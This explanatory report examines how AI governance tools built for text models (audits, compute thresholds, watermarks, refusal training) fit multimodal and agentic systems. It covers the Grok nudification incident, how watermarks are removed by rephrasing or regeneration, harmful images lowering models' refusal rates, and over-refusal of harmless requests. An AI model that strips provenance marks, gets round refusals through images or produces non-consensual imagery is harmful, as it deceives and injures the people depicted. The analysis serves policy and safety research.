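# Governing AI systems that go beyond text or change after release: how far rules built for language models apply

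## What does governance built for language models assume?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company practices meant to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. Much of it took shape after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and drew more than 100 million users in two months. ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text how to continue a passage and uses that ability to answer questions. Legislators, researchers and companies designed their safeguards with such products in mind. They assumed that a company would train a model, test it, stop changing it and then let the public type questions to it.

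The leading models of 2026 work with images and sound as well as text, and they act as agents, running programs and using websites with little supervision. "Text-only" therefore describes the models these governance tools were first built for better than it describes today's systems. Many systems also keep changing after release, for instance by storing memories of their users. Whether a given safeguard still works for such systems depends on the assumption behind it, which differs from tool to tool.

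### The basic terms

A model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or feedback, for instance to make it refuse requests for malicious software.

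People use a model as part of a system, which also includes its instructions, memory, tools, filters and interface. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a service's operator places before every conversation. The context window holds whatever the model can take into account at one time, including the system prompt, the user's questions and the model's earlier answers. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call each exchange inside one window a turn and treat conversations in separate windows as separate sessions.

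A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio, video or robot movement, and a multimodal model handles more than one. An agent is a system that takes actions through tools, software or machines, with limited human direction at each step. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or model and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses a system in its own work. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant is a provider, and a bank whose programmers use it is a deployer.

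### One release, from training to replacement

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life cycle of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. If CodeBot's maker were one of the largest AI companies and did business in Illinois, most of the governance tools it would face during that cycle would be in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

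The maker begins by training CodeBot on code collected up to some cutoff date, and the compute threshold applies at this stage. Illinois regulates general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. California and New York use the same figure, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois act. The EU has its own compute thresholds. Compute is a rough stand-in for danger, but a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do. The heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

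Next, the maker freezes the weights, so CodeBot no longer learns from the people who use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this step is easy to miss, although everything that follows depends on it.

The maker then tests the frozen model before release, and a government institute may too. Testers might check whether CodeBot writes malware on request, how much it helps with exploiting known software flaws, and whether the code it writes is secure by default. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, developers currently test the version they intend to release and some variants of it, such as one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The variants give an idea of what a user could get out of the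 model by fine-tuning it.

Developers next document the model, usually in a system card or model card, a public report on what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what its limits are. Illinois requires a transparency report at or before release, and a system card can serve as one. The report must list the model's supported languages, output modalities, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law's threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

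Once CodeBot is on sale, three further tools apply. An output filter is a second program that screens what the model produces and blocks what it classes as harmful; similar filters screen users' requests. In an incident report, the developer tells the authorities that something has gone badly wrong. Illinois and New York require the report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but all three shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The third tool is an outside audit, carried out by an independent examiner. From 2028, Illinois will require one every year from the largest developers, who may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result.

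After some months, the maker gathers feedback, trains and tests a second version, and replaces the first with it. The cycle then starts again, and so does the duty to publish a transparency report, which in Illinois applies to new and "substantially modified" models.

### The three-layer audit

The idea of an outside audit predates these laws. An early proposal, *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), recommended separate audits of the developer, the model and each application built on it.

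In the governance audit, the examiner checks whether the company's procedures are good enough to catch the risks of its models, whether it has kept a dated record of its design choices, training data and tests, and who is responsible for what. This requires the deepest access of the three audits, to staff, premises and documents.

The model audit comes after initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggested examining at least four properties: how well the model performs, how well it handles unexpected prompts, how hard it is to extract private training data from it, and how truthful it is. For truthfulness, they pointed to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 fields that yields a percentage score, but noted that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field. The auditor needs access to the model's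 parameters but not to the company's internal affairs.

The application audit examines a finished product, such as a tool that screens job applicants. The auditor checks that its purpose is lawful and consistent with the uses the developer intended, then studies its effects on people before and after launch. Sending inputs and observing outputs is usually enough.

Each audit supplies material for the others. The application auditor receives the model auditor's list of weaknesses and checks whether the product's designers allowed for them. The developer receives records of how applications behave in use, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to act on them.

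This scheme anticipated some of what came later. Mökander and colleagues regarded language models as stand-ins for a wider class and named image systems such as DALL·E 2 as facing similar problems. They also argued that an effective audit must include continuous checks after release, partly because some systems can learn from new data. But they placed those checks at the application layer. The model audit takes place before release, and they explain in a footnote that a model, once "fixed", does not update. If the weights did change after release, the only audit designed to examine the model itself would miss it, and the change would be found only if an application auditor happened to notice its effects.

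Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, extended the scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code, keeping the same layers and timing. They reasoned that many risks of language models carry over to other generative systems, and that the most advanced models already learned from several kinds of media. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly divides the work of a company's own auditors into model, system and governance audits. It rates model audits as the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but also the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date.

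Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, shift the emphasis to the whole company, including models that it uses internally and never releases. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. They report that most outside assessment still relies on public information and publicly available products. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want every finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid.

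In 2023, Mökander and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had settled who should carry out the audits. Illinois and California have started to fill that gap. Illinois is the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California followed in September 2026 with two laws (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The first creates independent verification organisations to assess models and systems, and the second creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the first law, calls its framework voluntary.

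Under the Illinois General Assembly's mandate, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and on the quality of its internal controls. This is close to the governance audit of 2023. The mandate does not require the auditor to run new tests on the model or to examine the products that other companies build on it.

### Four assumptions

These tools rest on four assumptions: that the risk lies in text, that the system answers but does not act, that every user gets the version that is tested, and that one developer controls how the system behaves.

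Pre-release tests show the dependence on text most clearly. TruthfulQA consists of written questions, so a good score is evidence about a model's written answers but not about whether it can imitate a particular person's voice. Fraud by voice imitation is an established harm. Mökander and colleagues cite scammers who used generative tools to pose as distressed relatives and cheated thousands of people out of millions of dollars. The compute threshold does not have this weakness, because an operation counts the same whether the training data are sentences or video frames.

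Output filters are built on the assumption that a system only gives answers. When CodeBot answers a question, its reply does no damage until a person reads it and acts on it, so blocking the reply prevents the harm. But if CodeBot can run commands on a company's servers, it could delete a database and then report having done so, and filtering the report would be too late. The filter would have to check each command before it reaches a tool and assess its likely effects, which is harder than recognising forbidden content. Legislation has begun to cover such actions, though only partly. The Illinois General Assembly's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and cases in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

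The third assumption, that everyone uses the version that was tested, carries the most weight. Pacchiardi and colleagues call it temporal and user invariance, or in plainer words sameness across time and users. Because models choose their outputs partly at random, sameness does not mean that two people who type the same question get the same answer. It means that their answers come from the same spread of possible answers, today and in six months. In the paper's notation, a system after turn *t* of session *s* has an internal state *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, which may include earlier exchanges, stored memories and the weights. Its output to an input *x* is a draw from the distribution

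p(· | *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, *x*).

In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, *z*<sub>0,0</sub>, so the distribution of answers depends only on *x*. A test result then holds for every user until the next version. If the state can change through a long conversation, a stored memory or altered weights, the same question can produce different distributions of answers for different users, and the test describes only the starting state.

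The system card, for example, depends on the system staying the same. It describes one version at one time, and a buyer who consults it in June is relying on CodeBot still being what it was in January. Pre-release tests depend on this for the same reason. Monitoring after release does too, because developers calibrate their monitors on the pre-release version, as Pacchiardi and colleagues observe. If the system changes, a monitor may raise alarms over inputs the system has learned to handle, or miss kinds of failure that did not exist when the developer set it up.

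Developers do replace frozen models with new versions, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes that outsiders have little information about how often. But a frozen model changes only when someone decides to change it, so each change is an identifiable event, and the developer can test the model again before release.

The last assumption, that a single developer is in control, matters greatly for incident reporting. The Illinois General Assembly placed the duty to report on the "frontier developer", defined as whoever trains the model or starts its training. That developer has 72 hours to report, starting when it learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. This works well when the developer also runs the service, but less well when one company trains a model and many others adapt it. Mökander and colleagues already described the latter arrangement as typical in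 2023. They mentioned openly available models that outsiders keep retraining and uploading again, which makes it hard to say which version an auditor should examine, or when. A bank might fine-tune such a copy of CodeBot, write its own system prompt and connect the model to its payment software. If the result causes a disaster, the bank will probably know first, but the 72 hours begin only when CodeBot's maker finds out.

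## Do rules and measures shaped by text cover images, sound and video?

Unlike many of the safeguards described so far, the compute threshold does not depend on the risk being in text. But it takes effect only once a law has defined the models it applies to, and the EU and California have defined them differently.

### Which models the law covers

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. That is hard to check from outside, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a simpler test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

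The Commission regards 10²³ operations as typical for training a model with one billion parameters (roughly, weights) on a large dataset. Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. On that estimate, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's experts examined eight reference models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train, according to the news site PPC Land. An earlier draft of the guidelines set the threshold at 10²², so the final version covers fewer models, according to the law firm Freshfields. But when the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might be, The Stack reported.

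The Commission treats language as the strongest sign of generality, because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators have a narrower range, but the Commission included them because they produce content flexibly enough to serve many different tasks. Compute alone does not qualify a model as general-purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as examples of specialised models that do not qualify even above 10²³ FLOP. Conversely, a model that does not meet the Commission's test may exceptionally count if it is general enough, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

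The test depends only on what a model produces, not on what it takes in. A model that reads X-rays and writes reports on them generates language, so it meets the second condition. Models that turn written prompts into music or output only robot movements do not meet it, however much compute was used to train them. Such a model could still fall under the general definition, but someone would have to argue that it does. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

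Above 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks, and then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the line. This second threshold has no list of media attached, although it applies only to models that already count as general-purpose. The way of counting is also neutral. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must include the compute they spend on generating synthetic training data, even data they later discard, but may leave out failed experiments, and the estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. (A separate compute rule, set at one third of the original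 training, decides when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.)

California's main law on advanced models, SB 53 of 2025, requires developers to list output modalities in their transparency reports but does not mention modality in its definition of the models it covers. The definition applies to a "foundation model" trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A music or video model could therefore qualify on the same terms as a chatbot. In practice, the high compute threshold excludes most of them, and so does the law's focus on catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that risk much as the Illinois act does, and a faked voice or photograph rarely meets the definition.

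### The duty to mark synthetic content

The rules that deal most directly with images and sound are in a different part of the AI Act, Article 50. They apply to systems rather than models and have no compute threshold. A small image generator that one programmer trained at home falls under Article 50 if they put it on the EU market.

Under the second paragraph, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form so that others can detect where the content came from. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and the law allows for differences between types of content. Under the fourth paragraph, deployers must disclose deepfakes to the people who see or hear them. The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so text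 cannot be a deepfake. Deployers must disclose AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. California's AI Transparency Act separates the media further, requiring hidden marks in images, video and audio but not in text.

A code of practice is meant to show providers how to comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for combining several kinds of mark, on the grounds that no single technique is good enough. The Commission also consulted on guidelines for the whole article in autumn 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on drafting guidelines on transparency requirements*.

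The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, then gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement, but kept the starting date of 2 August for others. Legislators also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code, reasoning that it has limited legal effect. A company that follows the code is not legally presumed to have complied with Article 50.

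### How marks work, and what removes them

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random-number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The program then raises the probabilities of the green tokens a little before drawing. The sorting changes from token to token, so a reader doesn't notice the bias, but someone who holds the key can repeat the sorting and count the green tokens.

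In a passage of 200 tokens, a human writer who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the bias has raised the green share to 70%, the detector will find 140, a count that chance would produce about once in a hundred million passages. With only 20 tokens, the same 70% gives 14 green tokens, which unmarked text would reach about one time in 17, so a short message is weak evidence. The bias also works only when the model has more than one acceptable next token, which it may not when completing a line of code or quoting a statute.

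The text watermark is easy to remove without losing the meaning of the passage. Each token's list depends on the token before it, so replacing every second word breaks every pair and brings the count of listed tokens back to chance. Translating the passage or asking another model to rephrase it has the same effect.

An image has far more room for a hidden mark than text does. Suppose a picture measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A program adds or subtracts one level of brightness at every pixel, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, and nobody can see the difference. A second program detects the mark by multiplying each pixel's brightness by +1 or -1, following the same pattern, and averaging the results. If brightness varies by about 50 levels across the picture, an unmarked image will give an average within about 0.05 of zero, while the marked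 one will give about 1, or twenty times the usual chance deviation. Real systems train neural networks to place the signal where compression and resizing will not erase it. For audio, designers hide the signal under louder sounds.

A watermark embedded in an image's pixels can survive a screenshot, which copies the pixels, and a well-designed one also survives moderate cropping. A more thorough attack is to add noise to the image and have another generative model clean it up. This can remove the watermark because the second model redraws the fine detail that held it. Passing a recording through a model that re-synthesises speech has a similar effect on audio watermarks.

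With signed metadata, the generating program attaches a record of how it made the file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing even one pixel means the fingerprint no longer matches. Signed metadata is therefore hard to forge, but it is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms strip metadata when users upload a picture. The problem is worst for text, because people copy words out of a document without taking the file.

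The legal duty to mark AI-generated content is much weaker for text than for images, and unmarked content in either medium may still be AI-generated. Marking also depends on the provider's cooperation. People who run an openly available image model on their own computers can usually switch the marking off.

### The Grok images

Even a perfect mark addresses only deception. In the case that did most to bring image generators to regulators' attention, hardly anyone was deceived.

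In late December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, made it easy to edit posted pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Users began replying to photographs of women, and in some cases of children, asking Grok to put them in bikinis or take off their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the original photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and the following week announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

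Regulators used existing laws, few of which were about AI. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which obliges platforms to protect users from illegal content. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act into whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, under state law on child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry under the EU's privacy law. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

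Most of this worked because Grok was part of a social network. Ofcom acknowledged that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain cases. Ofcom would have had much less legal basis to act against an identical image generator outside a platform.

Tests for weapons and hacking risks before release could have missed the problem. xAI had signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which always requires developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To test for weapons risk, a tester asks the model for expert help with a pathogen and grades the answer. To test for hacking risk, the tester gives the model a practice network and watches how far it gets.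 A model could fail to help with either task and still undress anyone in a photograph, because that takes no rare expertise. Image editing is an ordinary, advertised function, and the danger depends on whose picture it is and what the user wants done to it.

The scale also differs, because a catastrophe threshold applies to one incident with 50 victims, and here a great many incidents had one victim each. To find the fault, a tester would have had to upload photographs of clothed people, make the requests that users predictably make, and count how often the system complied. The tests would also have had to include X's reply function, because public posting beneath the victim's own photograph was part of the harm, and testing the model alone would not reveal it. A record of refusing requests for sexual text would not have shown that the system would refuse to make sexual images, because safety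 training often carries over poorly from one medium to another.

The EU has since closed part of the gap. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material of real people without their consent. The law's explanatory recitals refer to the spread of "nudification" applications but do not name Grok. The ban covers systems built to produce such material. It also covers any system in which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions, such as data cleaning, refusal training, filters and ways of detecting abuse. This second part would fit a general chatbot, and it means a provider can no longer defend itself by pointing out that it intended its image editor for other uses.

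The ban on intimate material applies to images, video, audio "and similar material", and only to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's face, voice or body, so it excludes cartoons. The recitals set no such limit for child sexual abuse material. A written sexual story about a real adult seems unlikely to fall under the ban. A tester who checks whether a system will produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. To address this, the recitals treat red-teaming for this purpose as legitimate where national law recognises a defence for it. The Commission also gains direct powers under the AI Act over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, as Grok was in X.

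### Perplexity, a yardstick made for text

Lawmakers can add a ban to cover a medium they had overlooked, but extending a technical measure to another medium is harder. One of the most prominent proposals of late 2026 depends on a measure that comes from text prediction.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as a common yardstick and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

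Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and, before each, assigns probabilities to what might come next. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub> ).

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 3 ln 2. Their average is 2 ln 2, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the average itself, called log-perplexity or loss.

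In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes the case for perplexity as a measure. A good predictor of data is also a good compressor of it, and Pachocki regards most of what AI can do as a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training models to predict data. OpenAI's figures fit the idea. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Unlike most benchmarks, the measure has also continued to register progress as models improved.

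In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the data but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Loss describes the model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

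Kaplan also objects that companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A cap on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

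Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity kept improving at about half the pace of the best open models. If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would still welcome a cap, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. As an extreme example of gaming, they describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite.

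Perplexity per token may not be comparable even between two text models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the perplexity per token. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the word is just as probable but the perplexity per token is 4. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would fix this for text.

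No such repair is available across media. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published figures come from unseen parts of its own program code. The figures therefore do not represent even text in general. A developer could take a finished language model, leave its weights unchanged and attach a separately trained network that turns camera images into a form the model can read. The system could then interpret photographs, but its perplexity on code would be the same as before, so a cap would not register the new ability.

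A developer could compute a separate score for images by splitting them into tokens and having the model predict those. Pachocki's argument about compression would apply, since nothing in it is limited to words. But much of the information in a photograph is texture, such as the exact arrangement of grass blades, and a model can get better at predicting grass without understanding the scene any better. Many image generators also learn to remove noise from a whole picture instead of predicting tokens in sequence, so their training yields no perplexity comparable to a language model's.

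The link between prediction and ability is even weaker for robot control. One could measure how well a model predicts the recorded movements of a skilled human operator. But there are many good ways to pick up a glass, and a robot that reliably uses a different one from the operator's would score badly. Another robot might predict 999 out of 1,000 movements almost perfectly and drop the glass on the last, which would barely affect its average score over the whole recording.

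## Does safety training done in text hold for images and speech?

The Grok case left open the wider question of whether a model that refuses a harmful written request will also refuse it when part of the request arrives as a picture or a recording. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models mostly still refused when the words stated the harmful purpose, but they did so much less reliably when the harm was visible only in the picture.

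### How a language model comes to see and hear

A language model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then computes with those vectors. To add image input, a developer usually attaches an encoder, a separate network that cuts an image into small patches and produces a vector for each. A smaller network, the connector, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The model then processes patches and words as a single sequence. Speech can be added in the same way, with short slices of sound instead of patches.

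Google's open Gemma 4 models use two versions of this design. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, most of them have image or audio encoders whose weights stay frozen. The version with 12 billion parameters has no encoder and converts image patches and 40-millisecond chunks of sound directly into the language model's vectors. All sizes accept text and images, but only three accept audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page. The largest does not accept audio, so the results of a speech test on another Gemma 4 model do not apply to it.

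Some products transcribe speech before the model receives it. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists voice dictation as a form of text input for Claude Opus 5.5. The model then receives ordinary text tokens, so refusals learned on text should apply as long as the transcript is accurate. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, which might reveal distress, and any sign in the voice that the speaker is a child. A model that receives the audio directly could use these clues, but its refusals would then have to work on vectors computed from sound.

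### Why a refusal may fail to trigger

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction among the internal vectors. In simplified form, let *h* be the model's internal vector for a request and *r* the refusal direction. The model refuses if

*h* · *r* > *c*,

where *c* is a threshold set by safety training. Suppose a written request scores 5 and the threshold is 4, so the model refuses. When the same content arrives as a picture, its vector may differ by some amount *d*, and the score becomes *h* · *r* + *d* · *r*. If *d* · *r* is −2, the score falls to 3 and the model answers. The shift need not have anything to do with the harm. It may only reflect the fact that the encoder represents pictures differently from words.

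Researchers call this separation between image and text vectors the modality gap. *VLM-Guard* (2025) argues that the gap blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which is clear in the original language model. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) finds that models with larger gaps are more likely to answer harmful prompts unsafely. The gap appears when the developer first trains the model on images and persists through later fine-tuning. The correlation between gap size and unsafe answers does not prove that the gap causes them, since models with larger gaps may differ in other ways.

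Bigger models may not close the gap. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) finds that no linear conversion fully aligns existing image and text representations. The researchers attribute this to photographs and captions containing different information, so two things that are similar in pictures may not be similar in words. They therefore expect the mismatch at every scale, though they could test only existing models. A connector more complex than a linear one might also do better.

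How to repair a model's failure to refuse harmful pictures depends on whether the refusal mechanism stops working on pictures or merely receives too weak a signal. *MMAligner* (2026) presents evidence that the boundary learned from text remains active when a picture is present. *V-DEAL* (2026) suggests the same for video. It scored how close a model's internal state came to the region associated with refusal, and compared the scores with what the model did. When the written question was harmful, the model refused more often at higher scores. When a harmful video came with a harmless-looking question, the score was higher than for a harmless text, but often not high enough for the model to refuse.

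A second mechanism acts on the language model itself. After connecting the encoder, developers often train the whole model on questions about pictures. This changes weights that also produce refusals, and if the new examples contain few refusals, nothing keeps the old ones in place. Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that such training can make a model forget the safety training of the language model underneath. (Fine-tuning on other material can have the same effect.)

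A tester can distinguish forgetting from a modality gap by giving the model harmful requests in text alone. If the model refuses less reliably than it did before image training, that points to forgetting, since a modality gap leaves text refusals intact. This comparison requires the language model as it was before image training, which outsiders often do not have.

### Ten models, with and without pictures

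Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They tested ten openly available vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six were adapted models, made by attaching an encoder to an existing language model. Developers released the other four as natively multimodal.

The researchers combined each of 472 harmful purposes with three kinds of question and eight image conditions, which gave about 11,300 tests per model. Each question was an outright harmful request, a neutral question about the activity in the picture, or an unrelated harmless request. The image conditions included no picture, a blank one, a safe photograph and a harmful picture. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for five of the combinations, and the averages are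 simple means of the ten rows.

| Model | Harmful request, no picture | Harmful request, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Harmless request, no picture | Harmless request, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 6.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 2.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 1.1 | 24.8 |
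| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (native) | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 2.4 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking (native) | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 2.7 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B (native) | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (native) | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | 92.6 | 90.9 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 18.0 |

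When the text stated the harmful request, adding a picture made little difference to most models. With 472 requests per cell, chance can move a rate near 90% by about three points either way, so most of the changes between the first two columns are small or negligible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a clear exception, whose rate fell 14 points. A blank picture left the average almost unchanged at 92.5%. These effects are milder than the "drastic safety degradation" that *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety* describes in earlier models, where even blank images could lead to harmful answers.

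The average refusal rate fell to 65% when only the picture was harmful, and rates varied much more between models. Qwen3.5-9B and its "thinking" variant, which reasons at length before answering, refused written harmful requests at similar rates, 99.6% and 98.5%. With a neutral question and a harmful picture, they refused 93.4% and 50.8%. Native training did not reliably help, since the four native models' rates ranged from 10% to 93%.

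Harmful words seemed to trigger refusals even when they appeared inside a picture. When the picture contained harmful text instead of a harmful scene, the average refusal rate for neutral questions rose to about 88%. The models could read the text, and Li and colleagues infer that reading it triggered the refusals learned in training on text.

The last two columns show how ordinary users are affected, using harmless requests unrelated to the picture. A harmful picture raised the average refusal rate on these requests from under 3% to 18%. Li and colleagues stress how low most of these rates are and conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. But the increase shows that the models also respond to pictures, sometimes wrongly. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 42% of the harmless requests when the picture was harmful, yet answered almost half of the neutral questions about harmful pictures.

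The researchers chose purposes that models widely refuse in text, so the rates in the first column are probably higher than they would be for harmful requests in general. GPT-4o could only label an answer as refusing or complying, so a model that misunderstood the picture and gave useless instructions would have counted as complying. A 65% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the other 35% of answers were dangerous.

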